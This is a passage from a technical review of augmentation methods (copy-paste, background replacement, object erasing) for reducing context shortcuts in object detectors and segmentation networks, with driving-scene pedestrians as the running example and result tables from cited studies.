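The same trade-off applies to context models. A model that has learned where people usually stand in the training set will paste new people there. Dvornik and colleagues noticed that their model treated an object as a strong sign that another of the same category belonged nearby, so they added candidate boxes next to existing objects.

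Suppose, as an invented example, that a pedestrian detector's training set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 100 of them on the carriageway, and that half of the training locations without a person are also on the carriageway. The carriageway is then 50 times as common among locations without a person as among those with one, and a detector that learns these frequencies will treat it as 50-to-1 evidence against a person being there. A team then pastes in 5,000 more pedestrians. If a context model places them in the usual proportions, 50 land on the carriageway, so the share of pedestrians there stays at 1 per cent and the ratio stays at 50 to 1. If the team pastes at random and half of them land on the carriageway, the share rises to 17 per cent and the ratio falls to about 3 to 1.

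Relying on context can raise AP on ordinary test images, because people are less likely to appear on the carriageway in them. A gain in AP from context-guided pasting is therefore no reason to expect less reliance on context, and a small loss from random pasting may result from a real reduction in that reliance. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review of the field, lists avoiding unnatural positions as a benefit of context-aware placement, but a team that wants to weaken a shortcut needs some of those positions.

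Results on street images are consistent with this but do not settle the question. *CACP* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a captioning network to describe each image, then pasted in an object whose category matched the description. On CityPersons, mean AP was 55.7 without pasting, 56.1 with plain copy-paste and 57.7 with matched objects. These differences deserve caution because they are small and some gains reported elsewhere in the paper do not match the scores beside them. The results also come from ordinary street scenes, where matching the context should help.

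None of these teams measured context reliance. They all report AP or IoU on test images, and none ran a paired test. Dvornik and colleagues suggest that unrealistic positions "probably" make a detector ignore context, but they did not test this. In their closest experiment, they replaced every training example in five categories with a cut-out on a random background, and AP on ordinary photographs fell from 48.7 to 33.9. The drop could mean that the detector had stopped using context or that it had learned the objects badly. A paired test would have distinguished these explanations, and Zlotnikov and colleagues have since built a benchmark for such tests on COCO.

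A driving team can paste pedestrians with the right geometry, with feet on the ground and height matched to distance, but place them on surfaces where people are rare, such as motorway lanes and hard shoulders. The detector would still learn that pedestrians stand on the ground, but it would associate them less with pavements. Li and colleagues tested such geometry on cones and traffic barrels, placed where these objects normally stand, so its value for pedestrians in unusual places is still conjecture.

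### Cut edges as a new cue

Pasting can replace one shortcut with another. If every pasted object is a pedestrian, the cut edge around it always marks a pedestrian during training, and a network can learn this simple local pattern more easily than the look of a body. Real road scenes have no cut edges, so a detector that depends on them will miss real people.

Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, measured how blending affects instance detection, which means finding a particular product, such as one brand of cereal, rather than any cereal box. They trained a detector only on images of products pasted onto indoor scenes and tested it on real kitchens. Mean AP was 65.9 without blending and 68.9 when the edges were blurred. Poisson blending, which also adjusts the object's colours to the new scene, lowered it to 58.4, possibly because colour helps to distinguish one product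 from another. For one brand of rice, Poisson blending lowered AP from 57.7 to 20.7.

Mixing blending methods worked better than any single method, raising mean AP to 72.4. Making several copies of each scene that differed only in blending raised it to 73.7. Because the objects, positions and labels stay the same while the edges change, the detector gains nothing by learning one kind of edge. But each target still has some kind of cut edge, so Dwibedi and colleagues also pasted in distractors, products that the detector did not have to find, and mean AP rose to 76.2. If a scene contains as many distractors as targets, only half of the cut edges belong to targets, so the detector has to look at the object itself.

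The pasted images worked better as a supplement to real images than as a replacement. Training on real kitchen images gave a mean AP of 86.3, and training on both kinds gave 88.8. In a second set of kitchens that supplied no training images, mean AP was 41.9 after training on real images, 36.5 after training on pasted ones and 51.1 after training on both. This suggests that the pasted images helped the detector in unfamiliar surroundings, although they also contained more viewing angles, which Dwibedi and colleagues identify as a main cause of the gain. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) still uses the technique as a strong baseline for five detectors.

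Later studies of general detection found that blending mattered much less. Ghiasi and colleagues got 50.0 box AP both with and without blending. Ling and colleagues found that random blending changed AP by at most 0.2 points in either direction and made training about 20 per cent slower. Dvornik and colleagues got no benefit from distractors. They also cut out each object, slightly enlarged and recoloured it, and pasted it back over itself, so that every training object had a cut edge and the right context. AP on the same five categories was 51.6, compared with 48.7 for ordinary training. If the detector had depended on the cut edges, its accuracy on unedited test photographs should have dropped.

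The share of real objects in the training mix probably accounts for much of this difference. Dwibedi and colleagues trained on pasted products alone, so every object had a pasted edge. Li and colleagues also trained on pasted cones alone in their main experiment, where colour matching and blending together raised AP from 17.9 to 21.4. Ghiasi and colleagues mixed pasted objects with many untouched ones, which a detector can't find by looking for pasted edges. The pasted-back objects of Dvornik and colleagues are an exception, since all of them had been cut out. However, the team had varied the blending at random, and the enlargement may have helped as well.

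This explanation implies a risk when a driving team uses the remedy. Suppose the real pedestrians in the training data all stand on pavements and the pasted ones all lie on the carriageway. Most pedestrians in the dataset then have no cut edge, but every pedestrian on the carriageway does. The detector could learn to expect a cut edge on any person there, and it would still miss a real person lying in the road after an accident. The team can weaken this combined cue by also pasting pedestrians onto pavements and distractors, such as litter bins and cardboard boxes, onto the carriageway.

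Pasting can leave mismatches in brightness and sharpness as well as visible edges. A pedestrian from a sunny image looks too bright in a dusk scene, and a nearby pedestrian shrunk to a tenth of the original height may look sharper than a real one far away. Li and colleagues adjusted the hue, saturation and brightness of each cone to match the patch of road beneath it. Dvornik and colleagues kept the scaling factor close to 1 to avoid traces of resizing. Distractors need the same processing as pedestrians, because a difference in processing would itself be a cue.

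A detector trained on pasted people may respond to the same traces of pasting in a paired test. The team should therefore make its test images with different masks and blending methods from those used in training, in addition to checking for false detections on pasted objects.

Generative image models can insert a pedestrian or vehicle without cutting one out of another image. The model paints the object into a marked region and can add a shadow and matching light, which should make the edge less obvious. However, it may leave its own textures, and if it also sets the position, it is likely to place pedestrians where people usually appear in its training photographs. The team should therefore choose the region itself and use the same model to paint in bins, boxes and empty road, so that the model's traces appear both with and without a pedestrian.

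## Replacing or randomising the background

Background replacement is the reverse of pasting, since it keeps the pedestrian and changes the scene. Someone recorded on a pavement can then appear against a hard shoulder, a field or a tunnel wall, still labelled "pedestrian". Most of the experiments concern image classification, with one object per picture. The method is harder to apply to driving because a street frame contains many objects.

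### The steps

The software

1. masks the object;
2. cuts out the object and fills the hole, which leaves a complete scene without it;
3. repeats this across the training set, building one pool of objects and one of empty scenes;
4. draws an object and a scene independently of each other and pastes them together;
5. gives the result to the network with the object's label.

Step 4 makes the background uninformative by drawing it independently of the label. A background b is evidence for a pedestrian to the extent that P(b | pedestrian) exceeds P(b | no pedestrian). In the invented copy-paste example, the carriageway was evidence against a pedestrian by a ratio of 50 to 1. If the software ignores the label when it draws the background, the two probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1. A network that still gives weight to the background will on average have a higher loss than one that ignores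 it.

Unaltered images in the training mix preserve part of the correlation. If half of the images in that example get random backgrounds, the share of pedestrians on the carriageway rises from 1 to 25.5 per cent, while the share of other locations on the carriageway is 50 per cent. A carriageway background is therefore still evidence of about 2 to 1 against a pedestrian.

*Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) applies the same principle to images that a generator assembles from separate components. The method picks a random class for each component, and the classifier has to predict the class of only one, so the other components give no clue to the correct class.

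Making the masks takes the most work. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) presents AutoBackSwap, a version that needs few hand-made masks. For a dataset of bird pictures, an annotator spent a little over four hours marking which cells of a 16-by-16 grid contained the bird in 287 images. These labels were used to train a small network to mask the rest of the training set. The method applies two thresholds to the network's output. The cut-out bird includes only cells that the network is fairly sure about, to limit how much of the old background is copied with it. Every cell that might contain the bird is removed from the empty scene, so that no part of the bird remains there.

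Filling the hole with an inpainting network, which generates plausible scenery, gave the best results, but using scrambled background pixels or the image's average colour instead lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. The small difference is plausible because any trace of the hole comes from a randomly chosen image and carries no information about the new object's label.

### Factual and counterfactual images

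Cutting out an object also produces a scene without it, which can serve as a training example. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, trained classifiers on both products. A factual image keeps the object and its label but has a new background. A counterfactual image keeps the background and replaces the object with filler, and the network has to lower the probability of the old label. For an image x with label y, the loss is

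−ln p(y | x) − ln p(y | factual image) − ln(1 − p(y | counterfactual image)).

The last term is 1.61 if the network still gives "dog" a probability of 80 per cent on a lawn with the dog removed, and 0.11 if it gives 10 per cent.

The test used the nine-class ImageNet subset of Xiao and colleagues, with its same-class and random-class backgrounds. The first three columns of the table give accuracy in per cent, and the gap is the difference between the second and third. The last column gives the result of a paired test, which measures the rise, in percentage points, in the probability the model assigns to another class when the object is moved to a background from that class.

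| Training | Original images | Same-class background | Random-class background | Gap | Pull of the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 71.0 | 51.5 | 19.5 | 10.1 |
| Factual images, background pixels shuffled | 83.5 | 73.8 | 57.1 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Counterfactual images, object inpainted | 80.5 | 68.7 | 53.3 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Both, plus a penalty on sensitivity to background pixels | 81.9 | 72.5 | 58.0 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
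| Counterfactual images, object covered with background tiles | 81.9 | 58.8 | 46.5 | 12.3 | – |

Factual images raised accuracy on all the test sets but barely changed the background's influence on predictions. Chang and colleagues think the network mainly benefited from seeing more pictures of the objects. Counterfactual images lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5 points but reduced the background's influence by more than a quarter. A team that compared only accuracy would choose the factual images and miss this reduction.

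The gap can also be misleading. Tiled filler produced the narrowest gap in the table only because accuracy fell on both kinds of background, and fell more on the same-class ones. The test images also have tiled backgrounds, so the network had probably learned to treat tiles of a familiar background as a sign that the class was absent.

A detector doesn't need the extra loss term, because its ordinary loss already penalises a pedestrian box on an empty street. Once the pedestrian has been removed and the gap filled in, the scene can go into the training set as a frame with no pedestrian at that spot.

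### Training without a single counterexample

Many methods against shortcuts give more weight to the few training images that break the correlation, so they need such images. Roder and Schweighofer tested training without any, using Waterbirds, a classification dataset of landbirds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, 184 show a landbird on water and 56 show a waterbird on land. They trained a ResNet-50 once with these 240 counterexamples and once without. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

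| Training method | With counterexamples | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Ordinary training with heavy augmentation | 74.3 | 15.9 |
| Group DRO (minimises the loss of the worst group) | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting (retrains the last layer) | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Factual and counterfactual images | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 92.2 |

Deep Feature Reweighting balances the four groups, but two of them are empty without the 240 counterexamples, so it fell from 90.7 to 15.1 per cent. The two methods that edit backgrounds could make the missing combinations themselves. The gap between these two methods was wider when the classifier was a vision transformer, a different type of network. With that classifier and no counterexamples, AutoBackSwap reached 89.8 per cent, and the method using factual and counterfactual images reached 45.5 per cent.

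These results are direct evidence of less reliance on the background, since the worst group consists of birds on the wrong background. But the Waterbirds images are also composites, made by pasting cut-out birds onto scenes, so training on composites prepares a network for the look of the test images as well as for their unusual combinations of bird and background. Chang and colleagues similarly left one of their variants out of their ImageNet comparison because its training images were built in the same way as the test images.

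Spurious Vehicles, a second dataset from Roder and Schweighofer, avoids this objection and is closer to driving. An image generator produced all 4,096 images whole, so the test images have no pasted edges. They show sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. Half are for training and half for testing. In the training half, two of the vehicle types appear only in one pair of settings, and the other two types only in the other pair. In the test half, the pairs of settings are swapped. A classifier that relied only on the setting would therefore always choose a wrong vehicle type and score zero.

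Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 37.9 per cent and 9.5 per cent in the worst group, where guessing would give 25 per cent. AutoBackSwap reached 95.3 and 87.2 per cent. Training on factual and counterfactual images did about as well (95.3 and 87.5 per cent) but needed masks for the whole training set, whereas AutoBackSwap trained its mask network on 400 coarse masks. With accurate masks for every image, AutoBackSwap reached 96.3 and 90.1 per cent.

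The task is still classification, with one vehicle in each picture. The correlation in the training half is also perfect, which leaves more room for improvement than a real dataset would. Spawrious is a set of generated dog pictures in which a tenth of the training images break the correlation. On its easiest version, AutoBackSwap did no better in the worst group than ordinary training (88.9 against 89.1 per cent).

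### What changes in a street scene

A driving frame may contain thirty vehicles and pedestrians, many of them partly hidden by others. Pasting a single pedestrian into a new scene can leave an incomplete figure, such as a person whose legs were hidden behind a parked car. If all the labelled objects are moved together, their outlines still fit, but the pedestrian keeps the same neighbours and position in the frame, and the detector can still use both as shortcuts.

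The background also supplies negative examples for detection. A classifier learns from one label per image, but a detector learns from thousands of locations in each frame, nearly all of which contain no object. Street scenes include lamp posts, bollards, shop-window mannequins and tree trunks, which the detector must learn to distinguish from pedestrians. If a team replaces these scenes with beaches and meadows, the detector sees fewer of these difficult examples and may start to report bollards as people. The team therefore has to keep many of the original streets or choose new scenes that contain similar clutter.

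A new scene may also contain objects that nobody labelled. A small figure in the distance rarely matters in classification, but a detection loss treats an unlabelled person as background and penalises the detector for finding them. Suppose, for illustration, that a team collects 10,000 new scenes, a fifth of which contain people, and removes those in which an existing detector finds someone. If the detector catches 90 per cent of the scenes with people, 200 remain. The people in them are likely to be small, hidden or in odd places, because those are the people that detectors miss. Training on these scenes would teach the new detector to ignore the cases that the team wanted it to learn.

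### ContextShift: five detectors on new backgrounds

Zlotnikov and colleagues built the ContextShift benchmark to measure how detectors respond when an object's surroundings change. They made 131,885 test images from 4,952 COCO validation images, including some with rotated, resized or moved objects and some with artificial backgrounds such as plain colour or noise. They took natural backgrounds from Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million photographs in 365 scene categories, and used only scenes without detectable objects to avoid introducing unlabelled ones.

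They also scored how well each type of object suits each type of scene, using a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

score(o, s) = log [P(o, s) / (P(o) · P(s))] / (−log P(o, s)).

Here P(o) is the share of images that contain object o, P(s) the share that show scene type s, and P(o, s) the share that do both. The score runs from −1, for pairs that never occur together, through 0, for pairs that occur together as often as chance predicts, to 1. If 30 per cent of images contain a person, 1 per cent show a crossing and 0.6 per cent show both, the pair is twice as common as the 0.3 per cent that chance predicts, and it scores 0.14. In ContextShift, pizza scores 0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

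For each object, the software picked one scene from each of 30 score bands, from the least suitable to the most. It trimmed and softened the edge of the cut-out, adjusted its brightness and pasted it into each scene. The main test used 1,079 images, each containing a single object from one of 30 categories, including person, car and bicycle. The table gives the change from the original images.

| Detector | Share of AP kept | Missed objects | False positives | All predictions |
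|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 81% | +90% | −61% | −44% |
| D-FINE | 87% | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89% | +227% | −42% | −35% |
| RF-DETR | 78% | +184% | −53% | −43% |
| YOLO26 | 93% | +159% | −48% | −36% |

Faster R-CNN missed more than three times as many objects as before and still kept 89 per cent of its AP.

The percentages probably start from a low base, since a single object in a picture is fairly easy to find. When Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the test on images with several objects and followed one at random, misses rose by 24 to 72 per cent. False positives stayed about steady when they rotated objects and fell when they changed backgrounds. Part of this fall comes from the test design, because a scene without detectable objects contains little that a detector could mistake for one. The 44 per cent drop in predictions therefore includes lost false positives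 as well as lost objects, and overstates how many objects the detectors stopped finding.

A more precise measure is whether the detector produced any box, at any confidence, that overlapped the object by at least half. On the least suitable fifth of backgrounds, the share of objects with such a box fell by 22.5 per cent, while the average confidence of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3 per cent. Lowering the confidence threshold would recover some of the missed objects, but most had no box that overlapped them enough.

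Detection was best on moderately suitable backgrounds and got worse towards both extremes. The share of objects with an overlapping box fell by 3.6 per cent in the middle fifth and by 9.9 per cent in the most suitable fifth. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn a narrow range of what typical scenes look like, and that a pasted object's lighting or scale falls outside it. But the same pattern appeared, more weakly, in unedited COCO photographs, where the lighting and scale were real. Another possible explanation is that the most typical scenes, such as a shelf full of books, often contain many small or overlapping objects.

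The benchmark compares the edited images with the untouched originals rather than with a paste-back control, so the figures include any damage done by the editing. The team tried five blending methods, from a raw paste to strong smoothing. The size of the drop varied, but the suitability of the background affected detection in much the same way each time. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that the kind of background affects detection, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is.

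### Retraining a detector on swapped backgrounds

Zlotnikov and colleagues then retrained YOLO26 on about 118,000 COCO training images plus about 11,000 altered ones, using one kind of alteration per model, and tested each model on 990 held-out images. The first column below gives AP on the unaltered test images, and the others give the share of that AP kept on altered versions. All figures are percentages.

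| Extra training images | Ordinary AP | Kept on swapped backgrounds | Kept on shrunken objects | Kept on rotated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 34.6 | 81.5 | 59.4 |
| Swapped backgrounds | 89.9 | 38.5 | 84.9 | 63.5 |
| Shrunken objects | 90.3 | 35.6 | 93.5 | 61.9 |
| Rotated objects | 89.9 | 34.8 | 83.1 | 82.3 |
| Noise as background | 90.4 | 35.5 | 82.7 | 62.9 |

Training on swapped backgrounds raised ordinary AP by 2.2 points. Shrinking or rotating objects helped just as much, so the gain does not show that the detector relied less on background. Zlotnikov and colleagues say in one place that they made the extra images by editing training photographs, and in another that they edited validation photographs not used for testing. If the second account is right, the retrained models saw objects that the baseline had not, which could explain part of the gain.

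They also report 17.7 per cent fewer misses on ordinary images. However, AP and misses per image add up to exactly 1 for every model in their results, so the fall in misses is the gain in AP restated. The number of predictions rose by 36 per cent, but they don't report the number of false positives, which a driving team would need to know.

The extra images raised the share of AP kept on swapped backgrounds, their intended target, by only 3.9 percentage points. Training on rotated objects raised the share kept on rotated objects by 22.9 points. The baseline figure is also puzzling, because this YOLO26 kept 34.6 per cent of its AP on new backgrounds, while the one in the main benchmark kept 93 per cent.

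Zlotnikov and colleagues also credit background swapping with a gain of 11.3 points on kinds of alteration not used in training. They calculated this by comparing the retrained model's average over four kinds of alteration with the baseline's average over five. The fifth is swapped backgrounds, on which the baseline did worst. Over the same four kinds, the baseline keeps 87.2 per cent and the retrained model 88.0.

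The extra images made up only about 9 per cent of the training set, so most of the original correlation remained, whereas AutoBackSwap recombined all its training images. This difference could explain much of the contrast between the two results, but nobody has tested a detector in the same way with a larger share of extra images.

### Mixing pieces of street scenes

In segmentation, the network must label the background too, and one that learned to ignore everything around a pedestrian could not tell road from pavement. *Robust Semantic Segmentation with Superpixel-Mix* (Franchi, Belkhir and colleagues, 2021) therefore exchanges pieces of images together with their labels. The method divides an image into about 200 superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels whose borders tend to follow the outlines of objects. It then replaces a random selection of these patches with the same areas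 of another image.

The labels for the mixed image come from a "teacher", a slowly updated average of the network being trained. The teacher labels the two original images, and the software mixes the two label maps in the same pattern as the images. The network is then trained to predict the mixed label map from the mixed image. The teacher can use the whole street to recognise a car door, while the network has to predict the same label when part of another street surrounds the door. However, any mistake the teacher makes because of context becomes a training label, and a bound that Franchi and colleagues derive for the training loss includes the teacher's error.

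Franchi and colleagues tested Superpixel-Mix on altered copies of the Cityscapes validation images, in which textures such as water, sand and grass replaced the road. Mean IoU on the classes other than road fell from 76.5 to 54.5 per cent for an ordinary network, and from 79.0 to 59.2 for one trained with Superpixel-Mix. The Superpixel-Mix network led by 4.6 points on the altered images, but it already led by 2.5 on the normal ones. The remaining 2.1 points, a modest gain averaged over three training runs, are the evidence that it relies less on context. In one example with sand in place of the road and pavements, the ordinary network still marked some pavement, while the Superpixel-Mix network did not. Franchi and colleagues attribute the ordinary network's error to the association between pavements and people.

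The altered images contain artificial borders between the texture and the objects, and a network trained on mixed images might cope better with such borders. CutMix also exposes a network to artificial borders, by pasting random rectangles from one image into another. It raised mean IoU on normal streets to 78.4 per cent, but on the altered streets it scored 54.8, almost the same as ordinary training. Exposure to pasted borders alone therefore doesn't explain the result, although this check is only partial because superpixel borders follow objects more closely than rectangles do.

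This is the only result in this section from real street images, and it concerns segmentation. The failure is milder than in the motorway example, because the cars and people keep their usual positions in the frame and have the usual objects around them.

### Mask errors and implausible scenes

The effect of a mask error depends on whether the mask is too large or too small. Roder and Schweighofer tested this on Waterbirds by labelling a grid cell as bird if it contained a single bird pixel, if at least a quarter of it was bird, or only if all of it was. The first rule gave slightly lower worst-group accuracy than the quarter rule. The last lowered it sharply, probably because it cut off wings and beaks and left them in scenes that were supposed to contain no bird. Coarser grids, with 8 or 4 cells per side, also lowered accuracy considerably.

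A 16-by-16 grid would be far too coarse for a street, because each cell in a frame of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels would measure 128 by 64 pixels. With the camera of the traffic-cone example, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is 34 pixels high at 50 metres and would fit inside one cell. Driving teams therefore need pixel-level masks, and even small errors in these matter for distant people. If the pedestrian is 10 pixels wide and the mask is one pixel too large all round, the rim of old background adds 27 per cent to the cut-out's area. For a pedestrian ten times as tall and wide, it adds under 3 per cent. When the distant pedestrian is pasted onto a motorway, the cut-out therefore includes a sizeable strip of pavement, which still predicts the label.

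Trimming the mask causes the opposite problem. By default, ContextShift removes one pixel from the edge of every cut-out, which would remove a quarter of the same distant pedestrian. Some of the benchmark's misses on small objects may come from this loss rather than from the new background.

AutoBackSwap also does not account for geometry. It rotates, resizes and shifts the cut-out object at random, which improved its results on birds. On a road, this would produce pedestrians who float above the horizon or are as tall as a lorry, and would teach the detector to disregard size and position, which are useful for judging distant figures. Roder and Schweighofer warn that unrealistic composites could cause unexpected failures in safety-critical uses. Using scenes recorded with the team's own camera reduces the problem, because the horizon is in the same image row and a pedestrian can keep the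 same position and height after the swap. However, position and height then stay as informative as before, so the detector could rely on them more heavily once the background stops helping.

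## Erasing co-occurring objects from training images

Erasing removes one object that usually appears with the target, such as a parked car when the target is the pavement, and leaves the rest of the frame as the camera recorded it. This suits street scenes better than replacing the whole background, because the horizon, lighting and other road users stay in place. Erasing works on fewer shortcuts, though, because software can paint a car out of an image but not the street.

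### Two training images from one photograph

Most of the evidence comes from Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, who in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* edited photographs from COCO and from ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes with a label for every pixel. For each edit, their software

1. takes the annotator's mask of one object and widens it slightly, so that no rim of the object survives;
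2. deletes the pixels inside the mask;
3. fills the hole with plausible background, using an inpainting network;
4. removes the object from the image's labels.

They erased only objects that covered less than 30 per cent of the image, because the network would otherwise have had to fill in most of the scene. Roads, skies and fields were too large to erase.

A team can edit a photograph of a keyboard and a monitor in two ways to train a keyboard detector. Erasing the monitor leaves the keyboard without its context, and training on that image should reduce misses. Training on the image with only the keyboard erased should reduce false detections, since the model sees the context without the object. In a street image, the team could erase the parked car beside a pedestrian, or erase the pedestrian and keep the car.

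Neither edit puts a pedestrian on a motorway lane. In the invented copy-paste example, 1 per cent of the pedestrians were on the carriageway, and erasing the cars around them would not change that share. Erasing can weaken a detector's dependence on neighbouring objects, but it hardly affects the association between people and pavements.

### When the monitor counts for more than the keyboard

A classifier that recognises keyboards by their keys should give a higher score to any image that still shows the keyboard than to the one from which it has gone. Shetty and colleagues counted how often this fails. If S_c is the classifier's score for class c, and I − j is image I with object j erased, the violation rate for c is the share of images containing c in which

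min over j ≠ c of S_c(I − j) < S_c(I − c).

In one photograph, the keyboard classifier gave a score of 1.99 when the monitor was erased and 4.67 when the keyboard was erased. A violation occurs when erasing another object lowers the score below the score from erasing the target itself. Across COCO's 80 classes, the violation rate averaged 34 per cent. The computer mouse classifier had a rate above 90 per cent, despite an AP of 0.88. This measure is strict because it uses the lowest score, so the classifier can fail in nine ways on an image with ten objects. Using the average score instead gave a rate of 24 per cent.

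They then retrained the classifier in two ways. The simpler one erased a random object and kept the usual cross-entropy loss. The other added a hinge loss, a penalty that is zero when the scores are in the right order and otherwise equals the size of the error:

L = sum over c of max[0, S_c(I − c) − min over j ≠ c of S_c(I − j)].

For the keyboard photograph, the penalty was 4.67 − 1.99 = 2.68. After training with the hinge loss, the scores were 3.40 with the keyboard and 1.39 without it, so the penalty was zero.

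| Training | Mean AP, all COCO test images | Mean AP, images with a single object | Violation rate | Mean AP, UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.62 | 34% | 0.50 |
| Random erasing | 0.61 | 0.65 | 32% | 0.54 |
| Erasing with hinge loss | 0.60 | 0.63 | 25% | 0.52 |

The hinge loss had the best violation rate, as expected, because it minimises almost exactly what that rate counts, on the same kind of edited image. On UnRel, which contains real photographs, random erasing did better than the hinge loss, even though it had barely changed the violation rate. When the training set contained only images with at least two objects, the hinge loss did better, with a mean AP on UnRel of 0.51, compared with 0.49 for random erasing and 0.46 for ordinary training.

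### Cars, roads and pavements

For segmentation, Shetty and colleagues erased one object and checked whether the labels elsewhere in the image changed. Their measure for an affected class i and an erased class j is

AR(i, j) = (images in which the IoU of i changes by at least α) / (images containing both i and j),

where α is a fixed threshold. The measure counts improvements as well as damage. Erasing lamps, for example, helped the network to label ceiling lights.

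Some dependencies were reasonable. Erasing the plant affected the pot in 50 per cent of images, often because an empty pot looks like a bin. Others would matter for driving. Erasing cars changed the segmentation of the road in 21 per cent of images and that of the pavement in 22 per cent. In one example, the network marked a pavement where there was none. In four other networks, with mean IoUs from 0.324 to 0.420, erasing cars affected the pavement in 18 to 22 per cent of images, and the most accurate of the four was the most sensitive. Training with erased objects reduced the share of images affected from 21 to 9 per cent for road and from 22 to 14 per cent for pavement.

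Real photographs with and without cars provide a check that doesn't depend on editing. The figures are IoU.

| Test images | Road, ordinary training | Road, with erasing | Pavement, ordinary training | Pavement, with erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 407 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 258 with cars | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 149 without cars | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The retrained network did better on pavements without cars and slightly worse on pavements with them, as expected if it relied less on cars. A 19-point gap remains between the two groups, but reliance on cars may not explain all of it, since photographs without cars may show footpaths and courtyards that are harder to label anyway.

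ADE20K is a general image dataset that includes bedrooms and mountains, and its photographs don't come from a fixed camera. Dashcam recordings show fewer streets without cars, so a network trained on them could rely more on cars as context. But the network can also use the road's regular position in the frame, which could make it rely on cars less.

### Choosing what to erase

Shetty and colleagues compared three rules for choosing which object to erase. The first picks at random. The second favours small objects, with a probability inversely proportional to their area. The third, called hard-negative selection, favours classes that the network already segments well, so that it has to segment the harder classes without them as context.

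The second rule has a drawback for street scenes because it rarely erases large objects. If a sign covers 1 per cent of a frame, a pedestrian 4 per cent and a nearby car 20 per cent, the software erases the sign 77 per cent of the time and the car only 4 per cent. Yet the network used the car to tell road from pavement. The network in the road and pavement results above was trained with hard-negative selection, which doesn't penalise size directly.

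The experiments also included two ways of treating the filled hole, with the loss either ignoring those pixels or penalising the network for predicting the erased class there. Ordinary training reached a mean IoU of 0.377 over all 140 classes.

| Rule for erasing | Hole ignored | Erased class penalised in the hole |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.320 | not tested |
| Small objects favoured | 0.379 | 0.377 |
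| Easy classes favoured | 0.375 | 0.385 |

Random selection did badly because it often picked beds, sofas and mountains, which the inpainting network couldn't replace convincingly. The best combination raised mean IoU by 0.008, but the paper gives no spread over repeated runs, so it is safer to conclude only that careful erasing did not lower mean IoU. Filling the hole made little difference. With the same selection rule, the score was 0.379 when the hole was filled and 0.375 when it was left empty. Keeping the object in the image but ignoring its label lowered the score to 0.354.

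In a smaller experiment, a network had to label only cars, roads and pavements. With the full training set of about 5,000 images, erasing lowered the mean IoU from 0.774 to 0.742. On images showing just one of the three classes, where erasing should help, it raised the mean IoU only from 0.670 to 0.675.

Erasing appeared to help much more when the training set contained only images with at least two of the classes. It raised the score on test images with one class from 0.520 to 0.646. But the same network scored 0.82 on the full test set, 8 points more than the network trained with erasing on all the images. Removing a third of the training data should not improve the score that much, so something else may have differed between the runs. Erasing could still plausibly help more with such a training set, because artificial counterexamples help most when a dataset has few real ones.

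### Erasing at random leaves part of the correlation

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, object that random erasing ignores how often the two objects occur together. Their example is a COCO classifier that detected tennis rackets in 86.6 per cent of the racket images that included people and 41.2 per cent of those that did not.

Suppose that, in a set of 200 images, 90 show a racket and a person, 10 only a racket, 10 only a person and 90 neither. Erasing one of these objects from each image that contains either, and adding the edited copies to the originals, changes these counts to 90, 55, 55 and 110. Before the edits, 90 per cent of the images with a person had a racket, compared with 10 per cent of those without a person. Afterwards the figures are 62 and 33 per cent, so a person is still evidence for a racket.

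Random erasing does worse if the two objects rarely appear together. Suppose 10 images contain both objects, 90 contain only the first, 90 contain only the second, and 10 contain neither. Adding the edited copies changes these counts to 10, 95, 95 and 190. Only 5 of the 190 edited images still contain a racket, so a network could learn that any sign of editing means there is no racket.

Plumb and colleagues therefore first count how often the objects appear together and apart, then erase and paste objects until the racket is equally common in images with and without people. Where possible, they also make half of the edited images show the racket. On the full COCO set, they found 29 pairs of objects in which erasing one changed the classifier's answer about the other at least 40 per cent of the time. Retraining on all 29 lowered ordinary mean average precision (AP) from 64.1 to 63.7 and raised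 AP on a balanced mix of images from 46.2 to 47.3. On UnRel, mean AP for the affected classes rose from 38.9 to 41.3. In a smaller benchmark, their version of random erasing narrowed the gaps between groups but lowered balanced accuracy unless the correlation was very strong.

Road and pavement can't be balanced in this way, because nobody can erase a road convincingly. Plumb and colleagues faced the same difficulty with a classifier that separated runways from streets partly by the presence of aeroplanes. They erased the aeroplanes from images that had them and pasted aeroplanes into all the others. AP on the balanced mix rose from 48.9 to 83.2, while ordinary AP fell from 95.0 to 92.8. However, the marks left by erasing occur mostly in runway images, just as the aeroplanes did, so they are also correlated with runways. A driving team could use the same method with cars, but its edits could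 create the same kind of correlation.

### Traces of inpainting

An inpainted patch is often smoother than its surroundings, and its outline still follows the erased object. If the loss penalises predicting "car" inside every such patch, the network can reduce the loss by learning that smooth, car-shaped patches are not cars. Real frames contain no such patches, so this rule would do little direct harm there, but the network would have learned nothing from the edited images about pavements without cars. It might also mistake a distant, blurred car for an inpainted patch, a risk nobody seems to have measured.

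The hinge loss offers only partial protection. All the images it compares have been edited, so the model can't tell them apart by checking for an editing trace, but it can still use the shape of the patch.

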